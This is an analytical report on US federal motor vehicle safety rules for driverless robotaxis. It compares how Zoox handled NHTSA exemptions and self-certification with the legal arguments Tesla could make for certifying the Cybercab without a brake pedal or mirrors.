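News reports usually put the rule more simply. TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, for example, reports that Zoox needed NHTSA's approval because its vehicles lack steering wheels and pedals. This shorthand is fair because the standards still require a foot-operated brake, flat mirrors and a turn signal that cancels with the steering wheel, and a designer who removes the driver's place will normally remove all of those. The industry also sees such requirements as an obstacle. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), from the law firm Covington, reports that NHTSA received nearly forty comments on outdated rules, which identified, among other provisions, manual-control requirements that may impede automated vehicles.

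An application for an exemption has to name the standards that the car fails. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), Zoox asked for relief from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, window glass and windshield defrosting. It said that its car lacks the brake pedal that No. 135 requires, but it did not ask for permission to omit a steering wheel as such.

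So a car without manual controls may not need an exemption. Its manufacturer might find an unusual way to meet every standard, or might be right that some standards do not apply to a car without a driver. NHTSA can also change the standards, so the same robotaxi could need an exemption one year and not the next. NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that once it has finished its planned updates, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary".

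Whether a manufacturer can certify a car itself or needs an exemption depends on whether the car meets every applicable standard. If the Cybercab does, Tesla needs no exemption, but if it fails even one, Tesla could not lawfully certify full compliance. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, accurately contrasts Zoox, which petitioned for an exemption, with Tesla, which certified its own cars, but the contrast can make the two routes look like a cautious option and a bold one that are open to any manufacturer.

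### How a general exemption works

NHTSA handles general exemptions under Part 555 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, so lawyers often call them Part 555 exemptions. To grant one, the agency must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act, and that the applicant has established at least one of four grounds.

| Ground | What the applicant must show | Limits |
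|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship, despite a good-faith attempt to comply | Only for makers of up to 10,000 vehicles a year; three years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months; two years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test the vehicle, without unreasonably lowering its safety | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months; two years |
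| Equal overall safety | Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle at least as safe overall as compliant ones | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months; two years |

Tesla builds far too many cars to apply on the ground of hardship. Applicants with automated vehicles have typically relied on one or more of the other three grounds, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The last of these suits a robotaxi best, and Zoox applied on that ground.

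Under that ground, NHTSA compares whole vehicles. A car with no mirrors is worse than a compliant car at showing a driver what is behind it, but its manufacturer can argue that cameras, software or better crash protection make up for the loss. The new-safety-feature ground is narrower, because the feature itself must provide at least as much safety as the standard it departs from.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards* (2026) requires an applicant claiming equal overall safety to describe in detail how its vehicle differs from a compliant one and to list any safety features that the standards do not require. The applicant must supply the results of any tests the vehicle failed, with figures for the shortfall, and of any tests showing that its overall safety exceeds what the standards would achieve. It must also show that compliance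 would prevent the sale of the vehicle, and state whether it intends to comply once the exemption ends.

A company that applies for an exemption therefore has to admit that its vehicle does not meet a standard. Zoox could say openly that its robotaxi had no brake pedal and argue that this did not matter. Tesla would have had to identify a standard that the Cybercab does not meet, which would contradict Moravy's position that the car meets them all.

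NHTSA publishes a notice of each application and invites comments. It gave the public 30 days to comment on Zoox's application and received 120 comments. The agency holds no formal hearing, but anyone interested can ask to discuss an application informally with an official. It then publishes its decision and reasons. The application is public except for confidential material, of which Zoox's contained a good deal. Even so, outsiders could see which standards Zoox's vehicle didn't meet and comment before NHTSA decided. Self-certification involves no such disclosure, so the public still doesn't know how Tesla reasoned about the brake pedal.

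### Conditions and duration

The statute lets NHTSA grant an exemption "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate". NHTSA says it used to impose terms infrequently, and when it did, it set them once for the vehicle's whole life. This worked badly for automated vehicles, whose software, speeds and operating areas can change within months. To write permanent terms, the agency had to guess what a vehicle would be doing years later, and it found that reviews took too long.

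In June 2025, NHTSA announced a different approach, in which the exemption permanently requires the manufacturer to accept continuing oversight. A separate operational authorization sets out what the vehicles may do for the time being. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the exemption, so the company can start at once, perhaps at low speed in one area, and ask for wider permission later.

An exemption's conditions can be demanding. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, the law firm Baker Donelson's analysis of the Zoox grant, lists monthly reports, remote assistants on duty at all times and NHTSA's power to order the whole fleet off the road if it identifies an imminent safety risk. NHTSA does not set comparable operating conditions for a car whose manufacturer has certified full compliance, though it can still investigate the car and seek a recall.

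The two-year limit applies to making the vehicles, so cars built in that period can stay on the road after it ends. According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, they remain subject to the terms of the exemption for life. A manufacturer that wants to keep building must reapply through the same process. If it files a proper renewal application at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

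NHTSA can also end an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act, or if the manufacturer obtained it with false or misleading information. Anyone interested can petition the agency to do so. Exempt cars still carry a certification label, but it lists the standards they are exempt from.

### What 2,500 cars a year means for a mass producer

The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year is generous for a company that wants to try out a robotaxi service. The first year of an exemption would have covered all of the roughly 1,000 Cybercabs that NHTSA counted at the launch.

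The limit of 2,500 cars a year becomes a problem when the factory speeds up. It allows ten cars a day at a plant that works 250 days a year. At the Cybercab's price of $29,990, a year's output would bring in about $75 million. At that rate, Tesla would need 400 years to build the first million of the cars that Musk plans. If Tesla's Cybercab registrations in Texas kept growing at November's pace, they would pass 2,500 in February 2027, less than six months after the first paid ride.

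The limit applies to "any 12-month period", so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by building 2,500 cars in December and another 2,500 in January. The manufacturer also cannot count on renewal, because each new exemption depends on a new finding by NHTSA. An exemption lasts only two years, while a car factory takes many years to pay for itself.

NHTSA's interim guidance applies the limit of 2,500 to vehicles that a company sells, leases or operates commercially on public roads, and the agency held Zoox, which runs its own fleet, to the same number. The statute refers to vehicles "to be sold", so a company that runs its own taxis might argue that it sells none. Tesla could have made that argument because the guidance is not legally binding, but it would have been a risky basis for building a factory, and it would not have covered the private sales that Tesla is now preparing.

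With an exemption, Tesla could still have lawfully built up to 2,500 cars a year while it waited for NHTSA to finish rewriting the standards. Instead it chose self-certification, which sets no limit on how many cars it can build.

### Earlier applicants: Nuro and General Motors

Before Zoox, the main precedent was Nuro's R2, a small electric delivery vehicle that carried no people and had a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Nuro, a Californian company, applied for an exemption in October 2018. NHTSA granted it in February 2020, on the low-emission ground, for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. The exemption meant Nuro did not have to fit mirrors or a conventional windshield, or meet part of the rule on rearview images.

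The R2 was an easier case than a robotaxi because low-speed vehicles have their own short standard, No. 500, in place of most of the rules for passenger cars. Nobody rode in the R2, so NHTSA also did not have to consider how well it would protect an occupant. Robomart, another company with a low-speed driverless vehicle, now has an application under No. 500 pending with the agency.

In February 2022, General Motors petitioned NHTSA for an exemption for the Origin, a passenger shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals that it was developing with Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary. NHTSA took comments that summer but did not reach a decision. In July 2024, GM shelved the Origin, citing uncertainty about regulation, and said Cruise would use a car with ordinary controls. GM withdrew the petition that October.

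Nuro waited about 15 months for an answer, and GM waited more than two and a half years without getting one. Zoox applied on 22 August 2025 and received its exemption on 30 July 2026, a little over 11 months later. This is some evidence that the new approach is faster, but it is only one grant, and NHTSA had already been dealing with Zoox's vehicle for years. When Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, GM's petition was the most recent example of what applying could involve.

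### The route for testing and demonstrations

A company that only wants to test a non-compliant vehicle has easier options, one of which requires no application. Since December 2015, section 30112 has let certain established manufacturers put non-compliant vehicles on the road "solely for purposes of testing or evaluation", provided they agree not to sell them afterwards. The manufacturer must have been distributing certified vehicles in the United States before that date, which rules out a start-up that had never sold a car. Tesla should qualify because it was already selling the Model S by then.

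Other companies can use the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, through which NHTSA grants special exemptions to vehicles with automated driving systems. The statute allows these exemptions for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing events, show, or display, and doesn't limit them to 2,500 vehicles or two years. NHTSA discusses the application with the company, then sends a letter with its decision and any conditions. It does not seek the public comment that a general exemption requires.

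Until 2025, NHTSA granted these exemptions only to imported vehicles because it had written its regulations for imports, although the statute did not require this limit. A company could therefore get quick permission to test a shuttle built in France but not one built in California. From 2016 through 2025, the agency exempted more than 460 imported vehicles for over 360 projects.

On 24 April 2025, NHTSA opened the program to vehicles built in the United States. Gullapalli (2025) reported in *NHTSA grants exemption to Zoox’s self-driving vehicles* that Zoox was the first to benefit, in August. The agency is also preparing regulations to make the change permanent.

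Neither route would have covered Tesla's launch in Austin. NHTSA says the program is for vehicles "not engaged in commercial deployments", and a taxi service open to the public is hard to describe as *solely* a test. Tesla could have used such a route to test the Cybercab on public roads, but it needed either a compliant car or a general exemption to offer paid rides.

### The changes of 30 July 2026

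Five weeks before the Cybercab's launch, NHTSA announced changes meant to speed up automated driving. It granted Zoox's exemption, published the interim guidance for applicants and invited comments on that guidance. It also set up a three-year, $5 million project with SAE to gather data for the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

The change most directly relevant to Tesla is that NHTSA can now exempt cars built before an exemption takes effect. Under the old regulations, an exemption covered only vehicles "manufactured on and after the effective date", so a company could not build cars first and have them exempted later. NHTSA has deleted that restriction, and its administrator can now decide which vehicles an exemption covers.

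NHTSA issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to comment afterwards. It has been in force since it was published on 31 July. The agency later moved the comment deadline from 31 August to 30 September at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group (NHTSA, 2026). After the deadline, it is to publish a final rule that answers the comments and makes any changes it considers appropriate.

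An exemption also does not automatically cover existing cars. Under NHTSA's interim guidance, it still "generally" applies to vehicles built on or after the date the exemption takes effect, so a manufacturer would presumably have to ask for older ones to be included and explain why.

If NHTSA concluded that the Cybercab breaks a standard, Tesla could therefore apply for an exemption and ask the agency to include the cars it has already built, an option it would not have had in June 2026. It would have to drop its claim of full compliance and show that the car is as safe overall as a compliant one. Even if the application succeeded, it might not excuse Tesla for having already put the cars into service. The new rule leaves the limit of 2,500 vehicles unchanged because the limit is in the statute, which only Congress can amend.

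## What happened when Zoox certified its own robotaxi?

Four years before the Cybercab's launch, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox certified that a car without manual controls met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA questioned this for almost three years. Zoox eventually accepted an exemption and agreed to remove or cover its statements of compliance. NHTSA then closed the case without formally deciding whether Zoox had misread the rules.

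### What Zoox argued

Zoox's vehicle is a rectangular electric cab that seats up to four passengers facing each other. It can drive in either direction and reach 75 miles per hour. It has no steering wheel, pedals, mirrors or windshield wipers. The company unveiled it in December 2020, spent the next eighteen months testing it, and attached a certification label on 30 June 2022.

Zoox certified its robotaxi knowing that NHTSA disagreed with it about the brakes. In December 2020, the agency had published an interpretation on how manufacturers may test unusual vehicles, in which it held that nobody could certify that a vehicle without a brake pedal met the foot-control rule in Standard No. 135. Zoox objected in a public comment the next month.

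In September 2022, NHTSA sent Zoox 20 questions and gave it two months to answer them under oath. Several questions in *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* reappear almost word for word in the order to Tesla, including those on turn signals, mirrors and the foot control. Others were specific to Zoox, such as how the company had decided which end of a vehicle that drives in both directions was the front. NHTSA also quoted a tweet in which Zoox said that cars have wipers so that people can see out in the rain, but "Zoox isn't a car".

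In its sworn answer of 7 November, Zoox (2022) told NHTSA that it had classified its robotaxi as a passenger car for legal purposes, listed the standards for passenger cars, and then considered which parts of each applied to its design. The public copy redacts what Zoox said about individual standards but leaves its general argument legible.

Zoox's argument starts from the Safety Act, which defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for *performance*. Zoox inferred that standards should set results and leave the design to the manufacturer. The Act also requires NHTSA to consider whether a standard is appropriate for the type of vehicle, and Zoox said this meant each requirement must be linked to a safety need. Where a standard "could be read to require" a manual control or other hardware, the company therefore looked at why NHTSA had written the standard and what it would do for safety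 in a self-driving car.

Zoox also pointed out that NHTSA had interpreted old wording flexibly before. In 1999, the agency allowed a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted by itself, although this violated the literal text of Standard No. 102. NHTSA read the text according to its purpose and promised to update the rule. In 2016, it accepted that a car could apply the brake itself to meet a theft-protection standard that requires "the service brake to be depressed".

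The 2016 letter is Zoox's best precedent because it concerns a computer doing what a driver's foot would normally do. But the phrase NHTSA interpreted in that letter does not mention a foot, while Standard No. 135 does. Also, in both precedents NHTSA announced the flexible reading, whereas Zoox adopted its own reading and certified the car based on it.

Zoox had a stronger case on testing. It said it could use NHTSA's published procedures unchanged for twenty standards and with minor adjustments for four more. For another three, it devised its own way of applying the controls and kept the rest of the procedure. The December 2020 interpretation supports this, because it lets a careful manufacturer certify a vehicle on which NHTSA could not run its exact test. That could justify measuring stopping distance without a brake pedal, but it could hardly justify leaving the pedal out, since NHTSA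 had rejected that idea in the same document.

### The investigation

NHTSA was not satisfied, and on 3 March 2023 it opened an Audit Query, AQ23001. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the agency would consider how far the certification depended on test procedures that Zoox had developed "unilaterally", or on decisions that some standards did not apply. The investigation covered a single vehicle. Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, who had sworn to the company's answers, called the investigation "an expected next step" in a statement quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Probes Zoox Self-Certification Process*.

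In 2024, three NHTSA employees examined two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas, using calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. That December, the agency sent Zoox an inspection report listing "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. NHTSA did not publish the report, but the Washington Post got a copy from state officials. The resulting article, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), lists the missing brake pedal, mirrors, wipers and defoggers among the findings. It adds that the missing steering wheel broke no rule because of changes NHTSA had made in 2022.

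Zoox stood by its certification, telling the Post that such equipment "makes sense for vehicles with human drivers" but not for a robotaxi that no human could drive. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, partly agreed, saying the findings did not necessarily mean the vehicle was unsafe and did not show how well it handled traffic. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, was harsher, describing Zoox's strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later".

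The inspectors also reported that the windshields were not made of the required type of glass, which could matter in a crash. The absence of a human driver does little to explain this one. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called it "a big screwup" and wondered what other faults only a crash test would reveal. The finding is a reason for NHTSA to check all of a manufacturer's certification, not just the parts in legal dispute.

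The report also put at risk Zoox's permission to test in California, whose rules require automated vehicles to comply with the federal standards. Wansley could not see how the state could let the testing continue without an exemption from NHTSA. California's motor vehicle department replied only that it knew the federal review was still open. Nevada had taken no action either.

### How the case ended

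On 5 June 2025, Zoox asked NHTSA for an exemption to demonstrate its robotaxis to the public. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith "under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, and said it was applying to resolve the matter. It expected an exemption to settle the concerns behind the Audit Query, and it expected to keep its cars on the road in the meantime.

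The letter is also evidence of what NHTSA thought. Zoox wrote that the agency considered certain hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors compulsory even on vehicles that only a computer can drive. In a footnote, the company suggested that NHTSA could resolve any ambiguity by reinterpreting the standards, but acknowledged that the agency saw an exemption as the only mechanism. Zoox addressed the letter to Peter Simshauser, the chief counsel who signed the order to Tesla fifteen months later.

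NHTSA (2025) granted the request on 4 August, with 28 conditions. Zoox could carry the public but could not earn revenue from fares. It could run no more than fifty vehicles at once until it had filed its first monthly report and met the agency to discuss it. The cars had to stay within named areas and local speed limits, such as 25 miles per hour in San Francisco, and keep off the roads in heavy rain, snow or fog. Each car had to carry a label warning passengers that it was exempt from federal safety standards, and Zoox had to cover or remove any statement that the car complied with them.

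NHTSA closed the investigation the same day. The investigation then covered 64 vehicles, and the exemption applied to all of them except some 2023 models that Zoox had withdrawn from public roads. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) gives the exemption as the reason for closing the case and mentions no fine or recall over the certification. It calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles when it could have sought an exemption.

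NHTSA never ruled on Zoox's argument. Its inspectors recorded *apparent* noncompliances, which could have led to a recall, but the agency stopped before making a final decision on them. Tesla can truthfully say that no such decision stands against a company in its position. But NHTSA had rejected the central part of Zoox's reading in 2020, repeated that position in 2022, and made Zoox take down its claims in 2025.

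### The commercial exemption

Zoox could now give rides but not charge for them. On 22 August 2025, eighteen days after receiving the demonstration exemption, it applied for a general exemption. NHTSA announced the application in September, asked the company further questions, and invited public comment on 11 March 2026.

The application covered parts of eight standards:

- No. 103, on defrosting and defogging the windshield
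- No. 104, on windshield wipers and washers
- No. 108, on lights
- No. 111, on rear visibility
- No. 135, on brakes
- No. 201, on protecting occupants who hit the interior
- No. 205, on window glass
- No. 208, on protecting occupants in a crash

The inspectors had also counted eight standards, and the faults the Post described match at least five of them. Zoox was now asking to be excused from many of the standards it had once certified that its robotaxi met.

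The list does not include No. 101, on controls and displays, although NHTSA had questioned Zoox about it in 2022. It also leaves out No. 102, on the gear display. NHTSA is now questioning Tesla about both standards. Their absence from the list suggests that a car without manual controls can satisfy them, and that Tesla's serious difficulties lie with the other three standards, which cover lights, mirrors and brakes.

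Business groups backed the application. The US Chamber of Commerce argued in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the exemption would speed up the spread of safe automated vehicles and help preserve American leadership in the technology. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) also wrote in support.

The transport unions' federation, TTD (2026), objected to "governing by exemption". It expected many more applications if Zoox's succeeded, and feared that the terms Zoox received would become the de facto standard for automated vehicles without a full rulemaking. It wanted NHTSA to write enforceable standards first. The federation also argued that Zoox had not properly explained how passengers would get out after a crash or system failure.

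NHTSA granted the exemption anyway, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, for up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period. NHTSA (2026) accepted that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, told Reuters in an interview that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (Carrier Management, 2026). He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately".

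That second remark explains many of the conditions. Comparing equipment can show that cameras can replace mirrors, but not how the car will behave at a fire scene. Three weeks before the grant, Zoox had recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke. Under the exemption, Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and Morrison said NHTSA would adjust the terms according to how the vehicles behave. The company must also tell the agency about major software and hardware releases, according to Baker Donelson. Its remote operators must all work in the United States, it must publish maps of where the vehicles run, and it cannot sell them to the public.

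These terms partly meet the unions' objections. NHTSA can collect data from the fleet while it writes permanent standards, and passengers can open the doors with an emergency release. But Morrison expected the first federal standards for automated driving only by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. Zoox's exemption expires six months earlier, so it may be the closest thing to a federal standard for such a vehicle the whole time it is in force, much as the unions feared.

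Even with the exemption, Zoox needed state and local approval to charge passengers. It planned to start charging in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to *Amazon’s Zoox cleared for paid rides in steering-wheel-free robotaxis* (Vimal, 2026).

### How far the comparison with Tesla goes

| | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Four seats, no manual controls | Two seats, no permanent manual controls |
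| Certification | June 2022; statements of compliance removed or covered from August 2025 | Certified before the September 2026 launch; still maintained |
| Exemption | Demonstration, August 2025; commercial, July 2026 | None sought |
| Paid service | Planned for Las Vegas from August 2026 | Austin, from September 2026 |
| Fleet limit | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months | None |
| Regulator's action | Special Order, 2022; Audit Query, 2023; inspection report, 2024; case closed, 2025 | Audit Query and Special Order, September 2026; no finding announced |

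Stan contrasts Zoox, which petitioned, with Tesla, which certified its own cars. That is accurate for 2026, but Zoox also started by certifying its own cars and kept to that approach for three years. Tesla's position now is closer to Zoox's in 2022. Each company had declared full compliance for a car with no brake pedal, and NHTSA had asked it to explain how the car complied.

Tesla, however, had more warning than Zoox. When it launched the Cybercab, the inspectors' findings on Zoox had been public for almost eighteen months, and NHTSA's closing report for a year. A careful manufacturer would have known that the agency expected mirrors and a brake pedal even on a car with no driver. That could count against Tesla if the dispute depends on whether it took reasonable care. Tesla may believe that NHTSA is mistaken, and an agency's opinion is not a court judgment.

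The two cases also differ greatly in scale. NHTSA was investigating one Zoox vehicle when it opened that case and 64 when it closed it, and none of them was earning fares. The Tesla case began with an estimated 1,000 cars. If it took as long as Zoox's did from Special Order to closure, it would last until August 2029. Leaving the question unresolved is a much bigger problem for a mass-produced taxi than for a few dozen demonstration vehicles.

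An exemption like Zoox's would also suit Tesla badly because it would cover at most 2,500 cars a year. NHTSA barred Zoox from selling its vehicles to the public, and if it set the same condition for Tesla, the company could not sell Cybercabs to private buyers.

The comparison is weakest on removable controls. Zoox said that a human driver could never operate its robotaxi, although its staff could drive one remotely for short distances to recover it. NHTSA did not ask Zoox about temporary pedals or steering wheels in its 2022 order, but it asked Tesla several questions about them. It is not publicly known whether a person can attach such controls to the Cybercabs now in service, or whether Tesla used any when it certified them. If it did, Tesla may be able to argue that the car met the foot-control rule with a foot control fitted, which Zoox could not. Otherwise, Tesla would need an argument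 much like the one Zoox made in 2022.

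## On what grounds could Tesla certify the Cybercab without an exemption?

Tesla has said several times that the Cybercab meets the federal standards, but it has never publicly explained how a car without a brake pedal or mirrors can do so. NHTSA's questions suggest two possible explanations. Tesla may believe that some standards do not apply to a car without a human driver (the inapplicability argument), or it may have certified the car with removable controls attached (the temporary-controls argument). It might also claim that a touchscreen or other unusual equipment satisfies some provisions. Tesla could have used a different explanation for each standard.

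### What Tesla has said in public

In April 2026, someone on X asked Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, whether the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year would apply to the Cybercab. He replied only "No", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026), published on 22 April. The limit applies only to exempt vehicles, so his answer implied that Tesla would not need an exemption. The next day, Electrek's *Tesla confirms Cybercab production has started despite delays in unsupervised driving* (2026) reported that drone footage showed Cybercabs already carrying compliance labels. Such a label records only the manufacturer's own declaration that the car meets the standards, though Electrek took the labels as confirmation that it does.

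On Tesla's 22 July earnings call (Tesla, 2026), an analyst said that NHTSA's head was trying to get rid of the pedal requirement, which had seemed like "a gating factor". He asked whether Tesla needed other things at the federal level to increase Cybercab production. "The short answer is no," Moravy replied. He may have meant that Tesla needed nothing at all, or nothing besides the change to the pedal rule. The second meaning would be awkward for Tesla, because a manufacturer certifies a car to the standards in force when it builds the car, and NHTSA had not yet changed that rule.

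Moravy also said that for a couple of years Tesla had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about its plans. That may help Tesla show good faith, but it does not show that NHTSA agreed with the company's reading of the standards. Moravy stopped short of saying the two were "in lockstep".

Before the launch, Tesla said it had relied on self-certification, and it told NHTSA that the cars complied. It did not respond when Condon asked for comment after the inquiry opened, and its later sworn reply is confidential. Tesla has not publicly named a standard or given a legal argument. Axios reasonably inferred that Tesla was making "essentially the same aggressive argument" as Zoox, but Tesla had not said so.

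Tesla's likely motive for certifying the car itself is the limit on how many vehicles can be exempted. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said in Claims Journal's *Musk's Vow to Make Lots of Robotaxis Conflicts With US Rules* (2024) that exemptions "aren't a viable route for a mass manufacturer" unless Congress raises that limit.

### The inapplicability argument

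The Safety Act requires a car to meet all *applicable* standards. NHTSA wrote many provisions in those standards to help a human driver see, reach or operate something. Because nobody drives the Cybercab in service, Tesla could conclude that those provisions would do nothing for safety and therefore do not apply. It could then certify the car without meeting them.

Some of the regulations' wording helps Tesla's case. They define a driver as the occupant who sits "immediately behind the steering control system". A Cybercab without a steering wheel seems to have no such occupant, so a rule that something must be "in view of the driver" is hard to apply literally. No Act of Congress prevents automated driving as such, either. Smith's *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands* notes that companies already deploy automated vehicles lawfully under existing statutes, although this does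 not settle what the equipment standards require.

One objection is that the standards apply by type of vehicle. Federal regulations list the standards for passenger cars, and a passenger car driven by software is still a passenger car. NHTSA started from that list in request 10.

The argument could also make exemptions almost pointless. Congress limited their number and told NHTSA to decide whether each one is in the public interest. If a manufacturer could ignore any provision it considered useless in its own car, it could avoid both the limit and the agency's judgment. Tesla could answer that a driverless car would still need an exemption from provisions that protect its passengers, such as the window-glass rule that Zoox's vehicle did not meet. That is a fair reply, but the manufacturer would still decide which provisions matter.

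### NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google

Google once asked NHTSA how to certify a very similar car, which it was developing without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA (2016) replied on 4 February 2016 in a letter to Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project.

Google had suggested several ways to interpret the word "driver". NHTSA could decide that the word had no meaning in such a car and that the provisions using it did not apply. It could instead treat the software as the driver or, for some provisions, treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver.

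NHTSA decided that the software was the driver. If no occupant can drive the car, it reasoned, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". A rule about what the driver must see therefore still applies, and the manufacturer has to show that the software receives the information. Manufacturers might have avoided such a rule if NHTSA had decided that the car had no driver.

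The results varied by provision:

- **Driver's seat.** Standard No. 207 required every vehicle to have an occupant seat for the driver. NHTSA agreed that software did not need one.
- **Gear display.** NHTSA agreed that the software was the driver for the rule that the gear position must be in the driver's view.
- **Rear visibility.** The information that No. 111 requires for the driver could go to the software, but NHTSA had no test to check that it was good enough. Until it had one, it would not accept that the car complied.
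- **Turn signals.** Google's car switched off its signal according to the position of the steering rack. NHTSA agreed that this matched its intention, but the rule also required a manual control for cancelling the signal, and the car had none.
- **Brakes.** NHTSA accepted the software as the driver here too, but held that this did not "overcome the plain language" requiring a foot control.

Tesla could argue that if a driver without a body does not need a seat, a driver without feet does not need a foot control. NHTSA's different answers seem to depend on the wording of the provisions. The seat was for the driver, so the agency could conclude that this driver did not need one. The brake provision requires a foot control without mentioning a driver, so changing the meaning of "driver" does not help. NHTSA wrote that an interpretation cannot change "the clear language of a provision", even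 if the agency thinks the change would be good policy.

On mirrors, the 2016 letter helps Tesla more than it helped Google. NHTSA's main objection then was that it had no way to test whether sensors gave the software an adequate view. Since the agency's December 2020 interpretation, the lack of an exact test has not ruled out certification. Tesla could cite both documents to argue that its cameras give the software, as the driver, the required information. But NHTSA's inspectors later recorded Zoox's missing mirrors as an apparent violation, so the agency evidently does not think the letter made mirrors optional.

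The letter also settles a point about the steering wheel. NHTSA agreed with Google that no standard "expressly" requires one.

Tesla may have trouble relying on the letter, because NHTSA limited it to the facts Google described, including that passengers had no means of steering. The Cybercab fits those facts less well the easier it is for a human to drive. Tesla staff can move a stranded Cybercab with a joystick on its touchscreen, and a person may be able to drive one with plug-in controls.

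The Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?* (2016) quotes the group Consumer Watchdog, which said NHTSA was wrong to treat the technology as a driver. The group cited reports from companies testing in California that counted how often a person had to take control. Those reports were a good reason to doubt the software's ability, but they do not help much in deciding who counts as the "driver" under a mirror rule when nobody can take over. Anthony Foxx, then Secretary of Transportation, called NHTSA's interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met the standards.

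In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) instead treats the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles as the drivers, telling senators that those companies operate the vehicles. This makes sense for deciding who is responsible for a crash. But he was not interpreting the equipment standards, and neither a company nor its software has any use for a brake pedal.

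### What NHTSA's own plans imply

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed limiting the foot-control requirement to vehicles that have manual driving controls. This is evidence against the argument that the requirement does not apply to cars without such controls, because the agency would have little need to exclude them from a rule that did not cover them. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley Austin, says that the existing requirements continue to apply until a final rule takes effect and that manufacturers can seek an exemption in the meantime.

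Tesla could reply that agencies sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it. That is plausible for the gear display rule. NHTSA proposed an exception to it earlier in 2026, but the agency had already agreed in 2016 that software could count as the driver under that rule, so the exception would partly write an existing interpretation into the text.

The reply is much weaker for the brake pedal. NHTSA evidently thought cars like Google's could not comply with No. 135, because it told Google that the agency would have to begin changing the standard so that they would "have a way to comply".

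Some observers think NHTSA's decision to exempt Zoox helps Tesla. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) cites NHTSA's observation in that decision that no federal performance requirements exist for automated driving systems. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, said this removes Tesla's driving software as an issue and "helps them toward self-certification". Tesla can indeed certify a car without proving that its software drives well, but its difficulty is with equipment. Zoox received its exemption because its vehicle lacked equipment that the standards require.

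Expecting new rules may be a sensible business reason for Tesla to start building the Cybercab, but it is not a legal ground for certifying the car under the old ones. Axios described the company as betting that its interpretation would survive scrutiny or that Washington would change the rules first. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, objects to how fast NHTSA is moving and told Axios that she saw "a finger on the scale" in favour of mass deployment, without evidence that the vehicles are safe. If she is right that the agency favours deployment, Tesla may have good reason to expect friendlier rules soon.

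### The temporary-controls argument

Under this argument, Tesla would accept that the standards apply and meet them with removable equipment. It might design the Cybercab with connectors for a steering wheel and pedals, and mounts for mirrors. Once a technician attached these parts, the car would have a foot control for its brakes, a wheel that cancels the turn signal, and flat mirrors. Tesla would certify the car in that state, then remove the equipment and use the car to carry passengers.

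Tesla can evidently fit such controls to at least some cars. On the July earnings call, Elon Musk said that the Cybercab has a new chassis and that Tesla needed driving data specific to it, which it had to collect using Cybercabs "retrofitted with steering wheels" as well as accelerator and brake pedals. His remark suggests that a person can drive at least some Cybercabs, which NHTSA had asked about, but he did not say whether Tesla relied on those controls when it certified the car.

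This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on a loose reading of the standards. A removable brake pedal is still a foot control, and the sentence requiring a foot control doesn't explicitly require it to be permanent. The argument becomes harder to defend once someone removes the pedal.

U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023) prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling any part of a device or design element installed to comply with an applicable safety standard. This "make inoperative" rule covers Tesla as a manufacturer and has no exception for cars that a manufacturer keeps for itself. It does not cover private owners, so a buyer could unplug a Cybercab's pedal without breaking the rule, but Tesla could break it by unplugging the pedal for the buyer.

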